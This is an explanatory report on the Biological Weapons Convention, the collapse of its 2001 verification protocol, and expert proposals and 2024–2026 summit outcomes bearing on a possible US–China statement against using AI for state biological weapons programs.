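# Joint US–China statements on AI and state biological weapons programs

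## What does the Biological Weapons Convention forbid, and why does it have no inspectors?

In a joint US–China statement on artificial intelligence (AI) and biological weapons, both governments would publicly promise not to use AI to develop such weapons. The statement would not have the force of a treaty. The idea also includes a second step, in which the two governments would together raise AI at the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The BWC, a 1972 treaty in force since 1975, bans developing, producing, acquiring and keeping biological and toxin weapons. These weapons spread disease-causing organisms, or poisons of the kind that organisms make, to harm people, animals or crops.

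The United States and China both belong to the BWC, so each has already renounced biological weapons. But the treaty lacks verification, meaning agreed procedures, such as declarations and inspections, for checking whether members comply. Any new promise about AI would build on this unverified ban.

### A ban that turns on purpose

The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* contains the treaty's text and a short history of its negotiation. Under Article I, parties agree "never in any circumstances" to develop, make, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of a kind or in an amount that has no preventive, protective or other peaceful justification. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

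Article I makes any biological agent illegal unless a peaceful purpose justifies the type and quantity held, so it needs no list of forbidden germs. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Under it, a laboratory may grow a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine for hospital staff. The same work, done by the same people with the same equipment, would be a weapons program if an army wanted the vaccine to protect its own soldiers before spreading the disease among an enemy's. A visitor to the laboratory might see no difference between the two.

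The criterion keeps the ban from going out of date. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) counts it among the treaty's key strengths, because it covers agents nobody had thought of in 1972 as well as the familiar ones. Toxins fall under Article I "whatever their origin or method of production". But the criterion also makes legality depend on people's intentions, which are hard to inspect. The list of forbidden acts begins at "develop" and leaves out research, so governments may study dangerous agents, and no article marks the point at which study becomes development. Article I also doesn't mention use, which is banned by the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The BWC reaffirms that ban.

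Article II gave parties nine months to destroy any weapons they had or convert the material to peaceful use. Article III forbids them to transfer such weapons to anyone, or to help any state or international organization make them. Article IV requires each government to prohibit and prevent the same activities on its own territory. Article V requires parties to consult one another if a problem arises. Article VI lets a party that finds another in breach complain to the UN Security Council with its evidence, and requires all parties to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. Article XIII makes the treaty permanent but lets a party leave on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

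Article VI is nearly useless between the United States and China because either country could block a UN Security Council investigation of itself. Both are permanent members, and permanent members can veto a decision to investigate, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*.

Nearly every country has joined the convention. UNODA's *Universalization Toolkit for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), a guide from the UN's disarmament office, lists 189 parties. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed but not ratified, and Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel have done neither. The United States signed on 10 April 1972, the day the treaty opened for signature. President Ford signed the instrument of ratification in January 1975, and the country became a party when the treaty took effect that March. China took no part in the negotiations,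 and in 1972 its representative at the UN called the result a "sham", partly because it did not cover chemical weapons. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) dates the country's accession to 15 November 1984.

### States and everyone else

Article IV also applies the treaty to private people, by requiring governments to stop anyone under their jurisdiction from making these weapons. Security Council resolution 1540 (2004) further requires governments to adopt and enforce laws against "non-state actors", such as terrorist groups, who seek nuclear, chemical or biological arms. UNODA sees a growing risk from such groups.

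Most AI policy on biology is aimed at people who lack the knowledge or materials to make a weapon. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check who their customers are and what they order, a practice known as synthesis screening. These measures do much less against a government. A state program has laboratories, trained staff and a budget. It can make its own DNA and train its own models without safeguards, and the officials who would have to enforce the law against it work for the government that is breaking it. The main restraint on such a program comes from other governments, through their intelligence services, the penalties they threaten and the commitments they obtain. A US–China statement on state weapons programs would be one of those commitments, but it would do little about terrorism.

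### What governments report to one another

In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange yearly forms, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Each April, governments are supposed to report for the previous year on their highest-security laboratories, vaccine plants, biodefense programs (research meant to protect against biological attack), unusual disease outbreaks, relevant laws and policy on publishing research. One form covers past weapons work.

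Participation is rising from a low base. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a bulletin by the analyst Richard Guthrie, lists 106 filings for 2023 and a record 113 for 2024, still only three parties in five. In August 2025, the head of the treaty's support unit in Geneva said that 102 governments had filed for the year and that 35 had never filed, down from 62 in 2020, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Each government decides whether the public may read its forms, and about 65 percent of the 2025 filings were open only to other parties. China has filed every year since 1989, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

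Few officials seem to read what other countries send. The support unit informally polled about sixty participants at a workshop for officials who handle the treaty in their own countries. Although these were the people most likely to care, 7 percent said they regularly looked at other countries' reports, and 59 percent said they hardly ever or never did. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, also question whether the forms are complete and accurate. Nobody has the job of checking them, and a government with a secret weapons program would leave it out. The head of the support unit told delegates that the forms are no substitute for verification and that their designers never meant them to test compliance.

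### Why checking is hard

The American, Soviet and other diplomats who drafted the BWC between 1969 and 1971 dealt with biological weapons separately from chemical weapons, which were harder to ban. Armies had used chemical weapons in modern war, and many states kept them as a deterrent. The United States argued that those states would not give them up without reliable assurance that their rivals would too, but that a biological ban need not wait for that. President Nixon had already renounced biological warfare in 1969, and no other government admitted to having a stockpile, so there was no declared arsenal for inspectors to watch being destroyed. Governments seem to have accepted a ban without inspections because they thought they were giving up little. The Soviet Union, which helped write the text, ran a huge secret program in breach of it. France abstained when the UN General Assembly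 endorsed the treaty by 110 votes to none, in part because it found the international controls inadequate.

Technical obstacles became prominent when governments later tried to add the inspections that the drafters had left out. Mahley (2001), who headed the American delegation to those talks, explained the obstacles in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* by comparing biology with chemistry. The ingredients of chemical weapons also have commercial uses, but economics limits the number of plants that produce them, and because the substances are toxic and corrosive, the plants have features that an inspector can recognize. Finding such a plant that a government hasn't declared is therefore a warning sign. An undeclared biological facility provides no similar warning, because almost any facility of some size could be turned to weapons work. Mahley said the United States alone had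 thousands of potentially relevant sites, "if not the tens of thousands", and that the list was changing all the time.

Pearson and colleagues reply that he made chemistry look more clear-cut than it is. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the parallel treaty that does have inspectors, plants don't have to declare anything if their output is below certain thresholds, or if they could make a listed chemical but don't. This correction is fair and narrows the gap between the two fields, but a gap remains because biological equipment is more dual-use (usable for both peaceful and hostile purposes) than chemical equipment.

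Violations are also harder to detect because a weapons program can be small and inspections take time to arrange. Organisms multiply, so a program does not need a large plant or a standing stockpile, and a small laboratory can be cleaned quickly. Inspectors who arrive weeks after a complaint may find a clean laboratory that looks no different from an innocent one.

Article I expressly permits work for "protective" purposes, which can look like weapons research from outside because people who design vaccines, masks or detectors need to handle the agents and think about how an attacker would use them. Even an honest government has reasons to keep this work secret, since an enemy could learn from a full account of its defenses where they are weak. Mahley, whose country had the most extensive biodefense program that any participant had described, saw no way to write rules that avoided this problem.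 In his view, declaration rules that allowed some secrecy would also let a cheat hide weapons work, while rules that captured everything would make the exposure of sensitive information "truly unbearable".

Companies also have secrets to protect. A plant's total capacity reveals the size of its market, and competitors can learn from its equipment layout how it keeps costs down. A firm may cover things up during a visit, but Mahley feared that doing so would encourage accusations, which the firm could answer only by revealing what it had wanted to protect.

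### The protocol of 2001

The parties spent a decade trying to overcome these difficulties. In 1991 they asked government experts to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. After the experts reported, a special conference in September 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all parties, to draft a legally binding addition to the treaty. Negotiations began in 1995, with about 55 states actively participating. Their working draft grew to 343 pages, with many disputed passages in brackets. In the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, proposed a 218-page compromise text.

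Pearson and colleagues compared what this draft protocol would have provided with what the treaty offers by itself. In shortened form:

| | BWC alone | BWC with the 2001 draft protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | CBMs, patchy and variable | Mandatory declarations, with measures to ensure that states submit them |
| Follow-up | None | Analysis of declarations; visits to randomly selected sites |
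| Unclear declarations | No procedure | Clarification procedure, including visits |
| Suspected breach | Consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council | Consultation, leading to an investigation |
| Investigation in the field | Possible through the UN Secretary-General, if the state concerned invites it | Yes |
| Investigation of a facility | None | Yes |

The final session opened on 23 July 2001, and over the first two days speakers for more than fifty states backed the chairman's text as the basis for a deal. On 25 July Mahley announced that the United States would not support it, "even with changes". He said the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons, and would put national security and business information at risk.

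Mahley doubted that inspections would deter cheating, partly because of how sites would be chosen. States would declare only a fraction of the facilities that a weapons program might use, and that fraction would be almost arbitrary. Inspectors would then visit a random sample of the declared facilities. Because visits would follow the distribution of biological industry around the world, most would take place in countries unlikely to cheat. He called this "twice-removed randomness". Stricter inspections would not have satisfied him either, because Washington had considered the most intrusive ones physically possible and concluded that even these would fail to give useful, accurate or complete information.

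Mahley also had political objections. Some delegations wanted states that joined the protocol to dissolve separate export control arrangements such as the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological goods. The United States refused to consider this. Mahley added that parts of the text would make Senate ratification unlikely. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that a senior State Department official counted 37 problems in all.

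Pearson and colleagues replied that the United States had helped write the group's mandate in 1994 and had proposed short-notice on-site measures. In 1998 it had joined 28 other states in calling for declarations, visits and investigations. The draft never required states to declare all of the tens of thousands of sites, only the most relevant ones. National surveys found 30 to 50 of these in Canada, about 40 in Italy and 50 in the five Nordic countries together. Their main complaint was that Washington had compared the protocol with perfect knowledge instead of the real alternative, which was the treaty alone, with its voluntary practices and its reliance on rumor and intelligence estimates. Several governments made similar arguments. Rissanen (2001), in *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision*, reports Brazil's view that no treaty could be absolutely foolproof and Australia's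 that the protocol would have made cheating harder.

The two sides were answering different questions. Mahley asked whether the protocol would catch a determined cheat, and his case holds up fairly well. The list of declared sites was manageable because it was short, but a government with something to hide would work elsewhere. The protocol allowed investigations of undeclared sites, but even Pearson and colleagues expected these to be "extremely rare events". Pearson and colleagues asked whether the protocol was better than nothing, and the American statement was weak on that question because it never compared the draft with the treaty as it stood. James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, had made that comparison two weeks earlier, at the House hearing for which Mahley (2001) wrote *The Biological Weapons Convention*. Leonard found the protocol clearly imperfect but thought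 American security would still gain from it.

It is uncertain whether the protocol would have passed with American support. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same decision, but Elisa Harris, who had coordinated that administration's policy on biological weapons, flatly denied this. An official close to the talks told Whitehair and Brugger that the United States was the only country there that did not support the protocol. But Rissanen notes that Iran and others had found the chairman's text hard to accept, and that some observers suspected a few states of endorsing it only for political advantage, since everyone expected the United States to refuse. China joined a collective statement of regret and made no public comment of its own at the time. Its foreign ministry now says it regrets that the talks failed.

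Most delegations saw no point in continuing without the United States. They could not agree on a final report because they disagreed about whether it should blame the United States. The group worked by consensus, and CBW Events (2025) observes that without that rule it could have continued, as a number of delegates wanted. The parties have not agreed on a protocol since. In 2022 they set up a working group whose agenda again includes compliance and verification. It held its ninth session in August 2026 (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026).

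## What has been proposed, and what have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

While members of the Biological Weapons Convention argue about verification, the United States and China have been holding separate talks about AI. Their officials first met to discuss it in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. According to the United States, they later agreed that humans must take part in military decisions. The two countries do not appear to have made any joint promise about AI and biological weapons.

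Several experts have tried to put biology on the agenda of these talks. Most want the two governments to cooperate against terrorists and other non-state actors who misuse AI, but few ask either government to promise anything about its own weapons work.

### What outside experts have asked for

Heslop and Keep made an early proposal in *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue* (The Diplomat, March 2024) that the two governments open their first official AI talks with the tools that could help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons. They worried most about biological design tools, AI systems that help scientists design proteins and other biological parts. A design is harmless until somebody makes it, so they favored rules on the machines and companies that turn digital sequences into physical DNA and RNA.

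Heslop and Keep thought the two countries could agree because neither wants these weapons to spread. China suffered biological and chemical attacks in the Second World War and has since accepted hundreds of international chemical weapons inspections. The United States had recently finished destroying its old chemical stockpile. Heslop and Keep also hoped that working on a shared danger would give both governments a fresh start after their quarrels over the origin of COVID-19.

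Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, made more specific requests before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. In *NTI CEO Christine Wormuth on Opportunities to Strengthen Security Through Cooperation*, she asked the two presidents to agree on joint steps against the misuse of advanced biology. Both countries would make synthesis screening mandatory, invest in safeguards and in tests of the biological risks of AI models, and share the methods that worked best. They would also help build national and international rules on mirror life, hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of natural molecules. Three months earlier, a joint statement by NTI (2026) and a Chinese arms control association had also called for rules on mirror life.

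The day before the Beijing meeting opened, Singer (2026) proposed in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the talks begin with testing. Singer works on China and AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. He wanted the two sides to compare how they check models for extreme risks before release, including how they organize "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But he warned that in dual-use fields such as biology, they should keep back the specialized knowledge they feed into models, because sharing it could increase the danger.

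Another reason to talk to Beijing is that anyone can download and modify many of China's leading models. Tech Policy Press's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites an evaluation in which one of them, Kimi K2.5, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

Chinese experts made similar suggestions that month, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping agreement unrealistic and preferred narrow topics where the risks are clearly shared. She counted the spread of biological and cyber attack capabilities to non-state actors among the most pressing dangers. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the 2024 nuclear statement by bringing in other nuclear powers and working out more detailed controls,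 and he listed terrorist misuse of AI as a separate subject for cooperation. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said China would exchange testing methods and incident reports with the United States but would not accept a framework that Washington had defined alone, a condition that would apply to any joint text.

McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, expects far less from the talks. He led American policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. He agrees that a biological weapon made by a non-state actor using AI could be catastrophic for both countries, and that they will eventually have to cooperate to prevent it. But he thinks Beijing cares more about catching up with American AI than about dangerous models, and uses safety talks to seek access to American technology. He would therefore limit the dialogue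 to safety while tightening chip export controls, so that a growing American lead gives China a reason to bargain seriously.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also call for modest talks, but without the pressure campaign. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution in July after the Beijing summit, they propose a standing exchange between technical experts from both governments. Each side would explain how it tests models and what safeguards it uses, without asking for anything in return. Their short list of topics includes models that make it easier to create or deploy biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They rule out a binding treaty and even shared norms as goals. They think it is too early to negotiate the "red lines" on biosecurity and other subjects that the industry analyst Paul Triolo had suggested, because the two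 governments first need to build some trust.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, makes a broader case for senior diplomacy in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026). He writes that AI could give terrorists dangerous capabilities, including new biological weapons that escape detection or treatment. His example of a danger that the two governments pose to each other is military AI that starts or escalates a conflict by accident. He does not discuss a government using AI for a secret biological program.

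Explicit calls for both governments to renounce AI in their own biological weapons work are hard to find, but two texts come close to parts of the idea. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) urged all BWC members, rather than Washington and Beijing as a pair, to turn a brief remark about AI in Trump's 2025 UN speech into a sustained dialogue. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, which Nathan Paxton wrote for the leaders' meeting of September 2026, is about what might lead a state to want biological weapons and how rivalry over AI could make each country more suspicious of the other.

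| Proposal | Date | Main request | Whose weapons work it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heslop and Keep in The Diplomat | March 2024 | Open the AI dialogue with tools that could help make chemical and biological weapons | Terrorists |
| Carnegie Endowment | December 2025 | Build on Trump's UN remark about AI at the BWC | States, through the treaty |
| Sullivan | January 2026 | Sustained senior talks on AI risks | Terrorists, where biological weapons are concerned |
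| McGuire | Before the May 2026 summit | A narrow safety dialogue with tighter export controls | Non-state actors |
| Wormuth | May 2026 | Mandatory synthesis screening, model testing, rules on mirror life | Misusers in general; the measures suit private ones |
| Singer | May 2026 | Compare ways of testing models for extreme risks | Misusers whom neither government can contain alone |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | July 2026 | Exchange tests and safeguards, with no bargaining | Not specified; the measures suit users of released models |
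| Paxton for NTI | September 2026 | Leaders should start work on AI and biological weapons | States |

### Why proposals favor non-state misuse

Terrorism is an easier subject to raise because both governments are potential victims. An official can suggest cooperating against it without accusing the other side or admitting anything about their own. Each country also benefits from its own measures. If China makes its DNA suppliers check their customers, China becomes safer even if the United States does nothing. So neither government has to trust the other before it starts, which is why MacCarthy and Schonander favor "parallel" action, a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment.

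A promise about state programs requires much more trust. Each government would be speaking about its own armed forces and secret biodefense work, and its promise would help the other country only if it was kept. Suggesting such a promise might also seem to accuse the other government of having a program.

For nuclear weapons, Wormuth asks the two governments to discuss their own arsenals and review their safeguards against accidental or mistaken use. They can do this because both openly possess nuclear weapons. Neither admits to having a biological weapons program, so their officials have no acknowledged arsenal to discuss and talk instead about misuse by others.

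Mandatory screening, however, would require new rules and inspectors and impose costs on companies, while a renunciation of state programs would only restate a policy that both governments already profess. That makes a renunciation easy to draft, but it is also why people who want practical results from a summit have asked for something else.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement, 2023–2024

Before Biden and Xi met in November 2023, the *South China Morning Post* reported that they were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons such as drones. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) describes the high hopes that followed. But the two presidents agreed only to hold talks. Their officials met in Geneva six months later, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence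 Governance* (2025).

The Geneva meeting produced little. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. McGuire recalls that the Americans described risks they thought both countries shared, and that the Chinese diplomats complained about controls on AI chips. Singer concludes that the two delegations had come to discuss different things. Sullivan, more generously, says that although the meeting had no significant results, the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. McGuire and Sullivan both served in the administration that sent the American team, and a Chinese participant might describe the meeting differently. None of the three says whether biological weapons came up.

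The same month, Paul Dean, an American arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to make a statement similar to Washington's existing commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *US asks China to declare AI will never control its nuclear arms*. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* reports a general belief that the delegations at the Geneva talks did not discuss nuclear decisions.

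Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account quoted in Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’*. They also stressed that both countries should weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly. Sullivan calls this the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on AI and national security. It created no treaty obligation and no way to verify either side's compliance.

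According to Sullivan, the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, even though few people want a machine to start a nuclear war. Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so accepting it would show that China disagreed with Moscow. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) also reports months of Chinese resistance to any talks on nuclear arms. One speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* says that Beijing changed its position once it saw that the world expected leadership from the two strongest countries and that it had little to lose by agreeing.

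American experts disagree about whether the statement could serve as a model. MacCarthy and Schonander think it could. They believe each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge and would have done so whatever the other did, so the negotiators only had to settle when and how to announce it. McGuire calls the nuclear case "likely a class of one", because he sees no other military capability in which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI. He also doubts that China would accept limits on its AI development.

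McGuire's argument is weaker against a promise on biological weapons than against most other agreements on military AI. Under the BWC, neither government has a lawful biological arsenal that AI could improve. A promise not to use AI for biological weapons would also leave China's AI companies free to compete. But McGuire also argues that nobody could verify an agreement on AI safety, and that objection applies fully to a promise on biological weapons. The year of bargaining over the Lima statement is also a warning that diplomats may need a long time to agree on a sentence even when neither side gives up any military advantage, particularly if Russia dislikes it.

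### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Official contact on AI risk lapsed after the Lima meeting. The Trump administration at first dismissed AI safety as a distraction. Its attitude changed in April 2026, when Anthropic, an American AI company, announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. The new talks grew out of a fear of cyberattacks, and biology was at most one of several concerns.

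When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the two governments agreed to talk about AI again but described the agreement differently. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would "set up a protocol" on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". China's Foreign Ministry reported a "constructive exchange" between the presidents, and its spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed on 19 May that they had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. The Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope. Bessent mentioned only non-state actors, not what either government might do with its own models, so the protocol he described would suit synthesis screening or model testing much better than a promise about state programs.

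Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks. In mid-July, MacCarthy and Schonander were still discussing who might attend the first meeting. They mentioned a rumor that China would send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's top leaders. They also worried about a repeat of the Geneva talks, with politicians on one side and technicians on the other.

The dialogue became more definite when Xi made a state visit to Washington in September. Before the summit, American officials had proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security, according to Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries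 had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", intended "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", and would hold the next exchange by November. They also agreed to create a communication channel for "SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House says both leaders agreed to use it.

The fact sheet did not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was also unclear what the governments would tell each other. Such a channel could matter for biology if, for example, one government learned that somebody had used a model to work on a dangerous germ. But a government that was itself breaking the BWC would be very unlikely to report it. Yonhap's summary of the fact sheet covers AI, Iran, North Korea, trade and energy, but does not mention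 biological weapons.

Xi's public remarks at the summit were general. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two countries had the ability and responsibility to manage AI for good and keep it under human control. The American side quickly set limits. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the administration has asked the G20, a forum of large economies, not to govern AI. A short statement by two governments about their own conduct could probably be acceptable to the administration, but a joint initiative at the Biological Weapons Convention might meet more suspicion.

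### Shenzhen, November 2026

The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reports that by late October, officials were discussing whether the next summit could result in cooperation on AI. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The accounts that followed differ in wording and scope.

In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks, and should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The fuller Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump called for more cooperation in agriculture, energy and "super intelligence", though Xi still uses the ordinary Chinese term for AI. Both reports record an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic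 stability" between the two countries, a phrase broad enough to cover a statement on biological weapons. Neither report mentions such weapons or records any specific commitment on military AI.

Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, uses a stronger phrase, reporting an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety, but does not list any. The phrase appears in neither Chinese account. It is not good evidence of a ban on AI-assisted weapons work, especially as Trump rejected global regulation of AI at the same time, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

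Bessent gave the most detailed American account on television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions. In the first, the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that the technology should not act on its own in major military actions. In the second, both sides agreed that a human must be involved before any "major military operation" begins. Only the first version would cover smaller operations. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

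Even the broader version would not prevent a state from using AI to develop biological weapons, because human scientists would run the program and human officials would approve it. Unlike a biological renunciation, the rule restricts who makes a decision, not what they may decide. Similarly, the Lima statement keeps humans in control of nuclear weapons without restricting the weapons themselves.

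Russian President Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a three-way meeting the same day. Their *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), published in full by Xinhua, has four points. These concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel, the immunity of state officials before international courts, and nuclear war, which "cannot be won and must never be fought". The three governments promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no date. The declaration does not mention AI or biological weapons. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters.

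The meeting shows that the three leaders will readily sign a general statement when it commits them to little. They could also have used the meeting to reaffirm the ban on biological weapons, since all three countries belong to the BWC, but they did not. The reason is not public. They may have disagreed about the subject, or nobody may have raised it.

There is no clear public record that the AI dialogue due by November took place as a separate meeting. Yonhap had taken "next exchange" to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If that reading is right, the two governments kept to their timetable, but with a conversation between leaders rather than the working session of experts that MacCarthy and Schonander wanted.

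Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Bessent described his approach to that meeting as "very realistic". The known agenda is trade. The two governments still have to complete planned tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide the future of their tariff truce.

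## What would a promise about AI add to a treaty that already bans the weapons?

A government that used AI to develop a biological weapon would already be breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Article I covers an agent according to its purpose, under the general purpose criterion, so the ban applies whether a scientist or a computer worked out the design. A promise between the United States and China not to use AI this way would repeat an obligation both have had since China joined the treaty in 1984. A summit statement would presumably not stop a government that was willing to break the treaty.

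This objection is correct about finished weapons but less convincing about the work that precedes them, because more of that work can now be done on a computer, and the 1972 text does not make clear when such work becomes illegal.

Another reply is that the BWC is out of date. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, writes that it assumes a complex supply chain that depends on human inventiveness and exists mainly within states. But his specific complaints are that the BWC lacks verification and money and that violators go unpunished, and a joint statement would fix none of these problems. He is most worried about private groups using freely available models. None of his points shows that Article I fails to cover a weapon designed with AI.

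### What a statement could do in law

Governments can agree on what a treaty's words mean after signing it. Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the standard rules for reading treaties, requires an interpreter to take into account "any subsequent agreement between the parties" about interpretation, as well as later practice that establishes such an agreement. The United States never ratified the convention, but *Draft conclusions on subsequent agreements and subsequent practice* (2018), by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, treats these rules as customary law that applies to all states.

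A US–China statement would have trouble meeting the test, because "the parties" means all 189 of them and the statement would show the agreement of only two. The International Law Commission gives less weight to practice that shows the agreement of only some parties, treating it as a supplementary means of interpretation under Article 32. An interpreter may, but need not, use such means to confirm a meaning already reached, or to choose one when the text remains ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. Even this assumes that a political statement counts as practice in applying the treaty, which a lawyer could dispute.

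The other parties could give the same words more weight by adopting them. At review conferences, where BWC members periodically examine how the treaty is working, they record "additional understandings" of its articles. VERTIC, a London organization that specializes in verification, includes a guide to these understandings in its collection *Background documents*. A US–China text on AI could become one of them, which would bring it much closer to the agreement among all parties that Article 31(3) describes.

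A joint statement could settle where permitted research ends and forbidden development begins, which the BWC leaves open. Suppose a military laboratory uses an AI model to design a virus for use in war, and stores the design as a file without making anything. Given the purpose, most people would call that development, but the laboratory's lawyers could argue that a file is not a biological agent and that the work is still research. If Washington and Beijing had both declared that designing a weapon on a computer counts as developing one, neither could easily make that argument later. The BWC does not send disputes to a court, so a court is unlikely to rule on the question, and the statement would matter mostly in arguments between governments.

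Careless wording could also do harm. If two major powers announce that the treaty covers AI, another government may claim that this was previously in doubt, or that the ban does not cover methods the announcement leaves out. The phrase "by any means, including artificial intelligence" would avoid most of that risk.

### Help for others, and the military's own models

When diplomats wrote Article III's ban on helping others acquire biological weapons, such help would have meant germs, equipment or trained people. Today a government could also provide a trained AI model, the data to train one or time on its computers. The article probably covers these too, but a joint statement could remove doubt by naming them. The statement could also cover help for private groups, which Article III does not mention.

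Publicly released models are harder to deal with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, cites a study that rated 23 percent of the highest-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5 percent were fully open source. Another study it cites found that only 3 percent of 375 tools had any safeguards. A promise never to release anything that might help a weapons program would block much ordinary science, so the two governments would probably promise only not to help knowingly. Weapons programs could then still get these tools the easiest way, through public release.

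Each government could also promise to keep its military's AI systems away from offensive biological work. This would add nothing to the law, because the BWC already binds the armed forces, but it might change what officials do. The manager of a military computing center cannot tell from a general ban written in 1972 which requests to refuse. To carry out the new promise, a defense ministry would have to write orders, decide who may run biological models and make somebody responsible. The other country could not see whether the ministry had done any of this, but the promise would at least give an engineer or a military lawyer a specific rule to cite when objecting.

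### What AI could change for a government

VCDNP's *Revolution or Evolution* (2026), a guide for diplomats from a Vienna research center, points out that biological weapons have traditionally required materials and equipment, specialized facilities and human expertise. A lone actor usually lacks all of these, but a state does not, so an AI model that explains laboratory work to a beginner offers a government very little.

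Most of the public evidence is about beginners. Harvard's Belfer Center considers lower barriers for inexperienced people the most immediate risk. Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned in an April 2026 statement that improving AI was lowering the expertise needed for misuse, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). In one test cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. In another study, models without safeguards gave people substantial help with harmless tasks that resembled steps in acquiring a weapon. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they were small and used weaker models.

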